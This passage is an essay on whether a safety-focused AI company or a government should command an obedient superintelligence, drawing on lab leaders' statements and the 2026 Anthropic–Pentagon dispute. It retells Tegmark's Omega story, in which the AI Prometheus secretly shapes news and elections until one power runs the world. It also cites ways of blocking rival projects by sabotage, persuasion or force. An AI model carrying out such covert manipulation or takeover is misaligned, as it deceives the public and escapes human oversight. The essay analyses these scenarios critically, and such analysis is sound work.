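# Is a safety-focused company a better steward of superintelligence than a state?

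## What it means to command a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, from physics to military planning to persuasion. Several companies want to build one, but nobody has announced one yet. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three founders of the company behind ChatGPT, called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

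To command a superintelligence is to have the final say over the orders it receives, including the power to change its standing instructions. Much of the writing about the danger of such systems asks whether people could keep one under control. If they could, somebody would have to command it, and people disagree about who. Some think that a safety-focused company, meaning a private firm whose stated purpose puts the safe development of AI above profit, would do this better than a government. Because that claim is about institutions, it helps to set the engineering aside and assume that the superintelligence reliably does what its commander orders. This assumption is generous, since in 2023 OpenAI described the safety of a superintelligence as an open research question.

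Obedience is close to what AI researchers call alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines a system as aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An obedient system must also succeed. And because designers and users can want different things, obedience requires specifying which of them the system obeys.

### One order, two commanders

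An order such as "stop every rival project" leaves most of the important choices open, including which projects count as rivals, how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, when the effort should end, and what means to use. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists sabotage, persuasion and force as ways the first project might keep others from building a superintelligence.

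Two commanders could give a superintelligence the same order to block rival projects and mean different things by it. The first fears that a careless competitor will release something dangerous, and wants the system to delay the few laboratories near the frontier, hurt nobody, and lift the block once those laboratories accept inspection. The second wants to rule, and counts as a rival project anything that could ever become a challenge. That soon includes foreign defence ministries, university departments, and perhaps the regulator who asked to inspect the commander's own machines. An obedient superintelligence would work out which meaning its commander intended and carry it out well. Its intelligence offers no protection against a bad intention, because understanding the intention better only helps the system carry it out.

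Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that a fully aligned system will optimise for bad outcomes if the people it serves have "thoughtless or even malicious goals". Thoughtlessness deserves as much attention as malice, because a commander with decent aims might give the same order hastily and in alarm, without considering what a nuclear-armed government will do when its laboratories stop working.

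Rulers have always been limited by their reliance on people to carry out orders, because some of those people refuse, leak or stall. An obedient superintelligence could do the same work without imposing that limit. The obvious remedy, giving the system standing rules such as never to kill anyone, can bind everyone except a commander who has the power to rewrite them. The definition of command therefore has to include that power.

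### Building, operating and having the final say

AI systems already have a small version of this structure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for the company's models, which gives every instruction an authority level and resolves conflicts in favor of the higher level. Users and developers can change many defaults, such as tone and format, but they can't override a smaller set of hard rules, including prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe. The company does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. Any employee may propose a change to the rules, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, so people at OpenAI, rather than users or developers, have the final say over the models' standing rules.

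Commanding a superintelligence means having the final say over what it does. This role is separate from building the system and from operating it day to day, which involves running the machines, assigning routine work and watching for faults. A company can build and operate the system without commanding it.

The US nuclear arsenal shows how separate the roles can be. Private contractors manage daily operations at the eight government-owned sites of the country's nuclear security enterprise, according to the congressional auditor GAO. Military officers handle the weapons once they are in service. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that only the president can order their use. General Mark Milley, then the country's highest-ranking officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

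Ordinary defence firms are in a similar position. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observes that the US government typically owns no stake in companies like Lockheed Martin but still controls much of what they do. The government is their main buyer, issues security clearances, places its own employees in their plants, and can make them put its orders first under the Defense Production Act. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work, though some authors use the term for systems well beyond that.) *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the government might obtain strategically important AI in the same way from companies that stay independent, and cites the military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have already received.

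The comparison with arms makers is imperfect, though, because a missile factory has no launch button, whereas the company that trains an AI system also gives it its standing instructions. Forethought expects that by default the governing board of the first AGI project would have ultimate authority over the system, both where the system's written constitution is unclear and where someone wants to change it. A government that buys the finished product would need some way to verify that the builder had not kept ultimate authority for itself. Someone has to deliberately separate the roles of builder and commander before the system is powerful.

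### Why the first commander might have no equal

All this would matter less if many people commanded comparable systems and could restrain one another. The worry is a decisive advantage, a lead in capability so large that no other actor could resist its holder. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this advantage is relative, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. Several states can already devastate the others with nuclear weapons but cannot make them obey.

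The usual explanation for how one project could get so far ahead is that AI systems will take over AI research. Each generation will then help build the next, and progress may speed up sharply, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A modest lead in time would then become a large lead in capability. In an invented example that simplifies capability to a single scale, a project with a six-month head start is about 1.4 times as capable as the project behind it if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

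Forethought says that whether this happens depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how far the leading project can go without outside suppliers. If progress is fast and sustained, and the project can go far without those suppliers, it might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, or disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative. Bottlenecks might slow the work, and competitors might catch up. Other countries might also threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they got a copy of the system.

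The same note ranks a private company as the least likely kind of project to end up as a de facto world government. The company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the firm, and can take it over by force. The forum post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* similarly argues that governments have a monopoly on force and don't need to build AGI to control it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) So anyone who wants the company in command has to explain how it would get there. Either officials fail to notice in time, which is more plausible if capability rises very fast, or they notice and consent, in which case the question becomes what a government ought to permit.

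Agreements to share power are also easier to reach before anyone knows who will hold it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that two countries racing to superintelligence should both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They could therefore agree in advance to share, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to do so. Similarly, nearly everyone in a country might now agree that no tiny group should seize control, but people who later find themselves close to it will be less keen on the restriction.

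### The candidates

"A company" and "a state" each cover several quite different commanders.

The smallest change a company can make from an ordinary firm is to become a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Bostrom notes that this gives directors more room to give up profit for the public good, though ordinary US boards already have considerable latitude. A nonprofit may also control the company, as at OpenAI, which has changed its corporate form over time, or a trust may appoint directors, as at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A firm can combine these forms, but none of them determines who gives the orders. Forethought distinguishes a system that answers to the chief executive from one that answers to the company's governance as a whole. One person commands the first, while the second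 is under a board, with the largest shareholders behind it.

The state in this comparison could be a democracy under law, where leaders need legal authority for their orders, courts and a legislature can reverse those orders, and voters can remove the leaders. It could also be an autocracy, where no court or election can reverse the leader's orders or remove the leader. An executive acting alone, meaning an elected leader who needs nobody's agreement for some kinds of decisions, falls between the two. The US president is in that position with nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order, and the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Some analysts estimate that a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide.

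A democracy can slide into this middle form without changing its constitution. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and Bostrom recalls that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt had died. Government control of superintelligence could work in a similar way. Comparing an idealised company with an autocracy, or an idealised democracy with a firm controlled by one person, would therefore prove little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that concentrated power has similar results in corporate and state hands, and that individuals have less agency in either case.

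Bostrom proposes a mixed arrangement in which companies develop AGI, investors and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the host government can still block dangerous products. He concedes that drafting regulations would take too long in a fast transition. Much would depend on executive discretion, as it does with field commanders in a war, and therefore on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions.

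### What makes a good steward

A steward holds a power on behalf of others and owes them an account of its use. For example, a trustee who manages a child's inheritance may not spend the money on himself, but the child can't order him to buy a particular share. A steward has less freedom than an owner, who may use a thing for private ends without explaining why. He has more freedom than an agent, such as an officer who transmits a launch order, who takes instructions and can be overruled by his principal at any point. Most people who favour either a safety-focused company or a state don't think it should own a superintelligence the way one owns a car.

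OpenAI accepted something like this in 2023. Its founders wrote that the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds within which AI operates, and that nobody yet knew how to design a mechanism for that. They also expected that an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy, would eventually be necessary. A company that submitted to all this would have fairly little discretion as a steward.

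The order to stop every rival project illustrates most of the qualities a steward should have. The commander should be slow to use or threaten force, even where force would work. That can mean giving up an available advantage, as the US did when, according to *Demonstrating Restraint*, it shaped its nuclear forces for strategic stability over the capacity to win a war against the Soviet Union. The commander also needs competence, which here means understanding the system well enough to foresee what an order will lead to, and protecting the system from theft. Finally, the commander should give weight to the interests of everyone the order affects, since most of them don't work for an AI company and live outside the commander's country.

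A commander could meet every standard of good management and still lack legitimacy, which is what political philosophers call the right to rule. Similarly, a stranger who takes over your savings and doubles them has managed them well but had no right to touch them.

The remaining requirement is correction, which means somebody must be able to stop the steward or reverse a decision after a mistake or a change of heart. This can conflict with the other requirements. The American launch procedure gives up nearly all correction for the sake of speed, and a commander who fears a rival's breakthrough may want to make the same trade. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that such a project avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Forethought also favours an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a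 set number of years, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat had. But somebody must be able to enforce that agreement, and if the commander already has a decisive advantage when the date arrives, the renegotiation will happen only if the commander allows it.

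## Who has argued for the company, and what they claim

The people who run AI companies have the most obvious reason to want a company in command of superintelligence, but in public they are lukewarm about the idea. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both defend building very powerful AI inside a private firm, though both have also said that governments should play a larger part. The bolder claim, that a company would make a better commander than a state, appears mostly in fiction and in critics' accounts of what the labs privately believe.

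### Altman: somebody other than Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory aiming at AGI. Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, and said the new laboratory would support regulation. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which opened in December 2015. In making the case for OpenAI, its founders compared one kind of private laboratory with another and said little about states.

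Altman describes his personal motive in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, saying that building AGI and making it "a net good force in the world" would be among the most exciting and useful things anybody could do. This is a reason to build AGI, but it leaves open who should control it afterwards.

OpenAI made a fuller case for itself in its early 2023 statement of plans for AGI. It had capped shareholders' returns to reduce its incentive to chase unlimited value and release something catastrophic along the way. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its for-profit interests, and could even cancel its obligations to shareholders. OpenAI had also committed in its charter to help other projects with safety, instead of racing them, in the late stages of AGI development. It warned in the 2023 statement that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence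 could do grievous harm, as could a misaligned system. But it also wanted the governance of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared", which is hard to reconcile with one company making the final decisions.

Altman says that in a well-functioning society, "governments would be doing the AGI project", along with nuclear fusion and much else. Since they aren't, he says, people can either lament "the gradual decline of state capacity" or do the next best thing and build great companies. These remarks come from Quotewise, a quotation site that gives no date or occasion for them.

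This argument leaves out arrangements in which a state lets others build a technology but decides how it is used, as the US does with its nuclear weapons. Altman may well be right that the American government could not have produced ChatGPT, but the government might still be able to control what OpenAI produces.

Altman later described a larger role for governments. In November 2025, while reporters were asking how OpenAI would pay for its expansion, AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) quoted him suggesting that governments might build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains from it. Around the start of March 2026, according to Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders*, he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He apparently didn't think this likely, and called instead for a close partnership between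 governments and the companies.

Later in 2026, he wrote in the *Financial Times* that elected representatives "must make the rules", according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. The newsletter also relayed a report that OpenAI had floated giving the US government a 5% stake, worth roughly $43 billion, with other major American labs contributing the same share. The money would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from the state's oil. A 5% shareholder collects a share of the profits but doesn't get the final say over any decision.

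### Amodei: uncomfortable, but not ready to hand over

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left and helped start Anthropic in 2021. Fortune (2025) attributes his departure to differences over AI safety. But in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with the journalist Emily Chang, he says disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, since people at Anthropic also disagree with him about safety. He says he left because he had stopped trusting the people he worked with and thought their values were not what they claimed.

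In November 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI. Three months later he had to defend such a decision by his own company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That evening an interviewer asked Amodei why Americans should trust the head of a private company over the federal government.

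In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave the most detailed defence by any lab leader of a company overruling a state on a particular point. He said a private firm may choose what it sells, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go to another supplier. He also said Anthropic was a good judge of what its models could do reliably, and that they were nowhere near reliable enough to fire weapons unsupervised. He argued that the law had fallen behind as well. The government could legally buy bulk data about Americans from private firms, which had caused little worry before AI because nobody could analyse it all. Amodei thought Congress should settle such questions, and agreed that a private company arguing with the Pentagon was "not tenable" in the long term, but he said Congress is slow and somebody had to set limits in the meantime.

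The interviewer objected that if AI keeps advancing at this pace, the government will never catch up and the meantime will last forever. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because the serious issues are few. That seems fair for the two uses in dispute, but I doubt it would hold for a superintelligence, which could give its commander new weapons and new ways of watching people faster than any legislature could discuss them. His point about other suppliers also holds only if there are some. The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors when Anthropic refused, but if one company had a decisive advantage, no competitor could take its place.

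By the summer Amodei was asking for more government power over his own industry. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the most capable models to airliners. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only because of those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like weaponizable nuclear material, in which case tougher measures might be necessary.

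In the same essay, Amodei worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He fears that a government's drone army would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. To show the danger from companies, he cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age, when firms grew powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. He therefore wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary firms do. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* summarises an interview in which he gave his own job as an example, since Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board and, through the board, remove him. He also said he would not have chosen for AI to develop mainly in the private sector, though he opposed an outright government takeover.

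Amodei said much the same on television on 13 September 2026. In a clip posted by the journalist Rupar (2026), he called it "very strange that this technology is being built by a private company" and said that the government and the public need a stake. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reports that he thinks a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, so he would look to a combination of democratically elected governments. Even then, he resisted the phrase "handing over" and preferred "some kind of joint governance".

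That phrase doesn't settle whether Anthropic or the governments would be in command. The governments would be if they could overrule Anthropic about what its system does, but not if they could only inspect and advise. Amodei also thinks a kill switch could be a viable option. Whoever held it would have a veto, which is much more power than an adviser has but less than the power to give orders.

### What Baker says Anthropic wants

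Some people in the industry don't believe this reluctance. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who gets very powerful AI (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). David Sacks, a co-host and former AI adviser to President Trump, called it "hubristic". He repeated his earlier charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture by frightening the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

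Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. Amodei had posted a long reply about regulation, in which he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running the models takes so much computing, but said this was very different from only one or a few companies being left.

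Baker's evidence is hearsay from people he doesn't name, and it has been flatly denied, so it is weak. Even if he heard correctly, predicting that one firm will take over the economy is different from claiming that it ought to rule, and by Baker's own account Anthropic shares its decisions with Washington. The regulatory-capture charge is easier to assess because the proposals are public. When the June essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted a new round of such accusations. The exemptions for small firms count against the charge, at least for start-ups, but they don't settle whether strict testing would also suit a company that already leads.

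According to Sacks, Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn thinks Sacks's account of regulation relies on a false dichotomy, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they must follow food-safety rules.

### Thierer's case against the state

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues generally against government control of AI. He opposes both "hard" nationalization, where the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" nationalization, where it takes shares or a cut of the profits. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives current examples of the soft kind. It cites Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government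 to own half of each large AI company, and reports that senior Trump officials had discussed stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Thierer's main argument is economic. He says markets show which ideas work because firms can try many of them, most of which fail. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to pick which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and it would make those choices politically. He adds that the history of state control over communications technology gives reason to fear for free speech as well as innovation. He prefers to address concerns about AI through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

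This is a good argument for having many companies, but not for putting a single company in command of a superintelligence, because a firm with a decisive advantage would end the competition Thierer defends, just as a government ministry would. The same objection applies to Sacks's argument. Thierer and Sacks would both prefer that no one have that much power, and if no one does, the choice between a company and a state matters much less.

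### Four arguments that are easy to run together

These statements contain at least four arguments for leaving a superintelligence with a company:

- A safety-focused company is better in itself, even compared with a state that is willing and able to take command.
- The company is second best. A state ought to do it, but states won't act.
- A careful company is better than a careless one.
- The company should hold command only until something better exists.

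I can't find a lab leader who publicly argues that a company is inherently a better steward than a state. OpenAI came closest in 2023 when it described its nonprofit and capped returns, but those features show at most that it was better designed than an ordinary company. Amodei's claim to know what his models can do reliably also implies that he knows this better than the Pentagon does, but that is a narrow claim about engineering.

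Altman holds the second-best view, which depends on governments staying passive. By 2026 they were less passive. Kahn notes that in June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Altman could still say that no government would have built it, since restricting a product is much easier than building one. But a state that can decide who may use a company's best model already has some control over it.

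Altman used the argument from carelessness for OpenAI against Google in 2015. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI six years later and have since used it against other labs, presumably including OpenAI. In each case the new company's founders were judging who was careful. They may have been right both times, but a third group could leave Anthropic and make the same argument.

Amodei calls his account of how a careful company helps a "race to the top". He argues that when Anthropic does something responsible, other labs copy it, some because they admire it and others because they would look bad if they didn't. He told Chang that being the leading company is valuable because it lets a company pull the others along. But a company that had left every rival far behind could no longer improve the industry by example, and would need some other reason for keeping its lead. The argument also includes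 no objection to stewardship by a careful state.

Amodei made the "until something better exists" argument in February 2026, when he said his company should keep to its position until Congress acted. OpenAI's plans in 2023 were similar. The company would run experiments in public input until the world's institutions could agree on how people may use AI. Anyone who argues this way should say what the better thing is and who decides that it has arrived. Amodei has at least named candidates, first Congress and later a group of elected governments. He hasn't said what happens if one of them acts and the company thinks it isn't good enough.

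The arguments that Altman and Amodei defend all come with an end date or a condition, so none of them supports giving a company permanent command of superintelligence. The case for the company no longer holds if states become willing to act, careless rivals drop out, or a better institution appears.

### The Omega team

The best source for the idea that a company might simply be the better ruler is the short story that opens the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). It follows the Omegas, a secretive group inside a technology company, whom the chief executive picked for their idealism as well as their talent. They build an AI called Prometheus, whose best skill is designing better AI, and within a day it has improved itself enough to be extremely useful. The Omegas keep it carefully confined.

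Prometheus first makes money by doing small online jobs, and then by producing popular animated films. The profits pay for new technology, which the Omegas sell through front companies to hide its common source. They then launch news channels, which earn the public's trust through accurate reporting before starting to shift its opinions. Politicians who favour the Omegas' programme, which includes cuts to military spending, win elections in one country after another. Wars become rarer and people become richer. Eventually a single power runs the planet for the first time, and the story ends with the narrator wondering what the Omegas plan to do with it.

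In the story that opens *Life 3.0*, Tegmark writes that the members of the Omega Team joined for much the same reason that physicists joined the Manhattan Project. They thought that if they didn't build superintelligence first, somebody less noble would. This is the argument from carelessness again. It gives them a reason to build their AI, Prometheus, before anyone else, but it doesn't justify their later takeover of the world's governments, when nobody is in a position to demand a justification from them.

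The story is useful because Tegmark grants the company so much. The Omegas mean well, their system does what they want, and most people's lives improve. A reader who still feels uneasy must be objecting to something other than bad motives or a faulty machine, perhaps that voters never learned whose programme they were voting for, or that no one could make the Omegas stop. Tegmark also doesn't need to consider what happens when the Omegas disagree among themselves. Forethought warns that the head of a company with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it, in which case the company's good intentions would depend on that one person's.

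### The argument at full strength

Put as an argument about real institutions, the strongest version goes like this:

1. A safety-focused company would be less militaristic than a state. It would be slower to seek advantage by force or the threat of force.
2. It would be more competent, because it understands the system better.
3. It would be more global in its concern, and give more weight to people outside its own country.
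4. These advantages outweigh the objections that nobody elected the company, that it must earn money, and that nothing outside it could correct it.
5. Therefore the company, and not the state, should command the superintelligence.

The first three premises compare a company with a state, so whether they hold depends on which company and which state are being compared. They are also separate claims, since a firm could be gentle but incompetent, or skilled but parochial. Designing the company differently might help satisfy some of them. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in AGI companies around the world, for instance, is partly an attempt to secure the third. The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Tegmark wrote the Omegas to satisfy the first three, and many readers will still reject the conclusion.

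The second premise also depends on the unstated assumption that a better builder would be a better commander. The evidence that AI companies are competent mostly shows that they are good at making AI. Amodei's answers in February 2026 involved both kinds of competence. He spoke as a builder when he said that his models were too unreliable to fire weapons alone, and few people were better placed to know. He also said that the government should not analyse bulk data on its own citizens even where the law allows it. That was a political judgement, and he may have been right, but not because of his expertise in training language models.

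The gap widens if we assume that the superintelligence is obedient. Much of a safety-focused company's expertise is in getting AI systems to follow instructions, and an obedient superintelligence would already follow the instructions of whoever commands it. The company that built it would still know more about its weak points and how to protect it from theft, but a state could hire people with that knowledge, just as it employs weapons scientists without letting them decide when to go to war.

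## Whether a company would be less militaristic

The claim that a company would be less militaristic than a state can mean three things: that a company has fewer aims that force could serve, that it would let its AI do less military work, or that foreign governments would feel less threatened if a company, rather than a rival state, commanded a superintelligence. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a company with no warlike aims could still sell targeting software to any buyer, and foreign governments might still feel threatened by a company that refused all military work.

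### What a company wants

The claim that companies have less militaristic aims than states is mostly right for companies as they are today. A state has borders to guard, allies to protect and old disputes to pursue, and it employs many people whose whole job is to prepare for war. Companies like OpenAI and Google have no borders to guard and don't promote people for winning battles. War would also hurt an AI company's business, because its customers live in many countries and most of its best chips come from Taiwan, where a war between the US and China would probably start.

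But companies may be gentle in large part because they have no armies. Iceland has no army either, and few people would take that as evidence of what Icelanders would do with a decisive advantage. No AI company has yet been able to win a fight with a government, so their conduct so far is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could.

The people who run these companies also take sides. In his February interview with CBS News, Amodei said that Americans have to "defend our country from autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia". He called defeating them an "existential need" and said nobody had stressed it more than he had. Wanting a democracy to be able to defend itself is very different from militarism. But Amodei has firm views about which countries should win, and if Anthropic commanded a superintelligence, it would not be neutral in their conflicts.

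### What companies have let armies do

The claim about permission is easier to test, because AI companies publish usage rules for their products. Over the past decade, most of those rules have become looser.

Staff objections were most successful at Google. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

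OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then deleted those words but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons or hurt people, and said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. Later that year it partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. OpenAI won a large Pentagon award in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won theirs the next month. The Intercept later sued for records of this work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and all four firms.

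Anthropic had no such ban. Amodei told CBS News that the company had been the "most lean forward of all the AI companies" in working with the military, and the first to put its models on classified systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this work. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

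The companies that people might nominate as stewards have moved towards military work. Their leaders usually defend this on principle, arguing that autocracies will have the advantage if democracies don't use AI for defence. They may be right, but a defence ministry would give the same reason, and a company that accepts it has adopted part of a state's outlook. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons after less than seven years, and it didn't need anyone's consent to do so.

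This record still supports a weaker version of the claim. The Pentagon wants to use AI for anything the law allows, and even the most willing of these companies have usually wanted somewhat tighter limits. In 2026, this difference led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Both bans had been in its military terms from the beginning. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

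Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of what the military wanted to do, with limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that as far as he knew nobody in the field had ever run into either limit. He opposed mass surveillance outright because he considered it an abuse of authority even where it is legal. His objection to autonomous weapons was provisional. He said Anthropic was "not categorically against" them, thought the US might need them if its adversaries had them, and had offered to help the Pentagon build prototypes in a closed test environment.

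He gave two reasons for waiting: today's models might shoot a civilian or a friendly soldier, and if one person or a few directed ten million drones, there might be nobody left who could refuse. Assuming that the superintelligence is obedient removes the first problem but makes the second worse, and the second applies to a company's chief executive as much as to a general.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic refused. *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the law and Pentagon policies already prohibited both. He objected to a supplier having the power to decide. Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Bond and Brumfiel that contractors don't usually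 have that power, because the government would then have to negotiate the uses of everything it buys.

Michael also had a practical worry. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, and Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. Michael also said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company, in real time, for an exception to one of its limits. If they did say that, a military commander might understandably refuse to depend on the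 company.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable.

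Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) notes that the US and Israel began large-scale airstrikes on Iran within hours. Anthropic had no say in the decision to launch the strikes and had never asked for one.

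### OpenAI takes the contract

For about a day it looked as if the leading companies might refuse together. On the 26th Altman told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their executives to resist the Pentagon's pressure. Of the large American labs, only xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

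OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work hours after the government cut off Anthropic. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and had the contract cite existing laws on surveillance and existing Pentagon policies on autonomous weapons. It also got permission to build technical limits, including a classifier that screens each request and refuses those that cross OpenAI's red lines. Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed" and said he had wanted to calm the conflict. He publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic.

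People at OpenAI disagreed about whether this kept the red lines or gave them up. Katrina Mulligan, who ran its national security partnerships, argued that a usage policy guarantees nothing by itself, and that OpenAI's technical safeguards protected more than Anthropic's contract had. A later finding by Judge Rita Lin supports her argument. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were "purely contractual", since the company could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor stop it. But Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the extra terms "window dressing". Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the contract probably did hold the Pentagon to current readings of surveillance law, but pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies on autonomous weapons at any time. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so outsiders can't settle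 the matter.

Whatever the terms were worth, the Pentagon lost one supplier for its classified systems and gained another on the same day.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had based its designation on two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, this split the case, because challenges under one law begin in an ordinary federal court and challenges under the other go straight to the appeals court in Washington.

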